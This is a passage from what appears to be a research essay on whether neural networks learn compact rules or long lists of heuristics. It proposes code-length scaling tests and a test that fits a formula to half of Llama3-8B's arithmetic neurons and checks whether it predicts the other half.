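Even if no one has found a short program for a task, there can be indirect evidence that one exists. If the task has a compact solution, its code length should level off as the training data grow, because further examples become predictable once a network has learned the rule. Sparser networks and better training methods should also keep making the solution smaller, and the solution should keep working far outside the training range. If the task is mostly a long list, the code length should keep growing with the data, and better methods should shorten it only a little. Finzi and colleagues expect such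 growth for typical datasets. Growth alone doesn't show that a task is mostly a list, because the code length also keeps growing when a network approximates a smooth curve more and more closely.

A more direct test is whether some of the heuristics predict the others. Researchers could fit a formula to half of the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B and use it to predict what the other half do. If it predicted them well, the heuristics would follow from a shorter rule, as they do in modular addition. If every formula they tried did no better than guessing from how common each type of neuron is, a list would be the best description they had.
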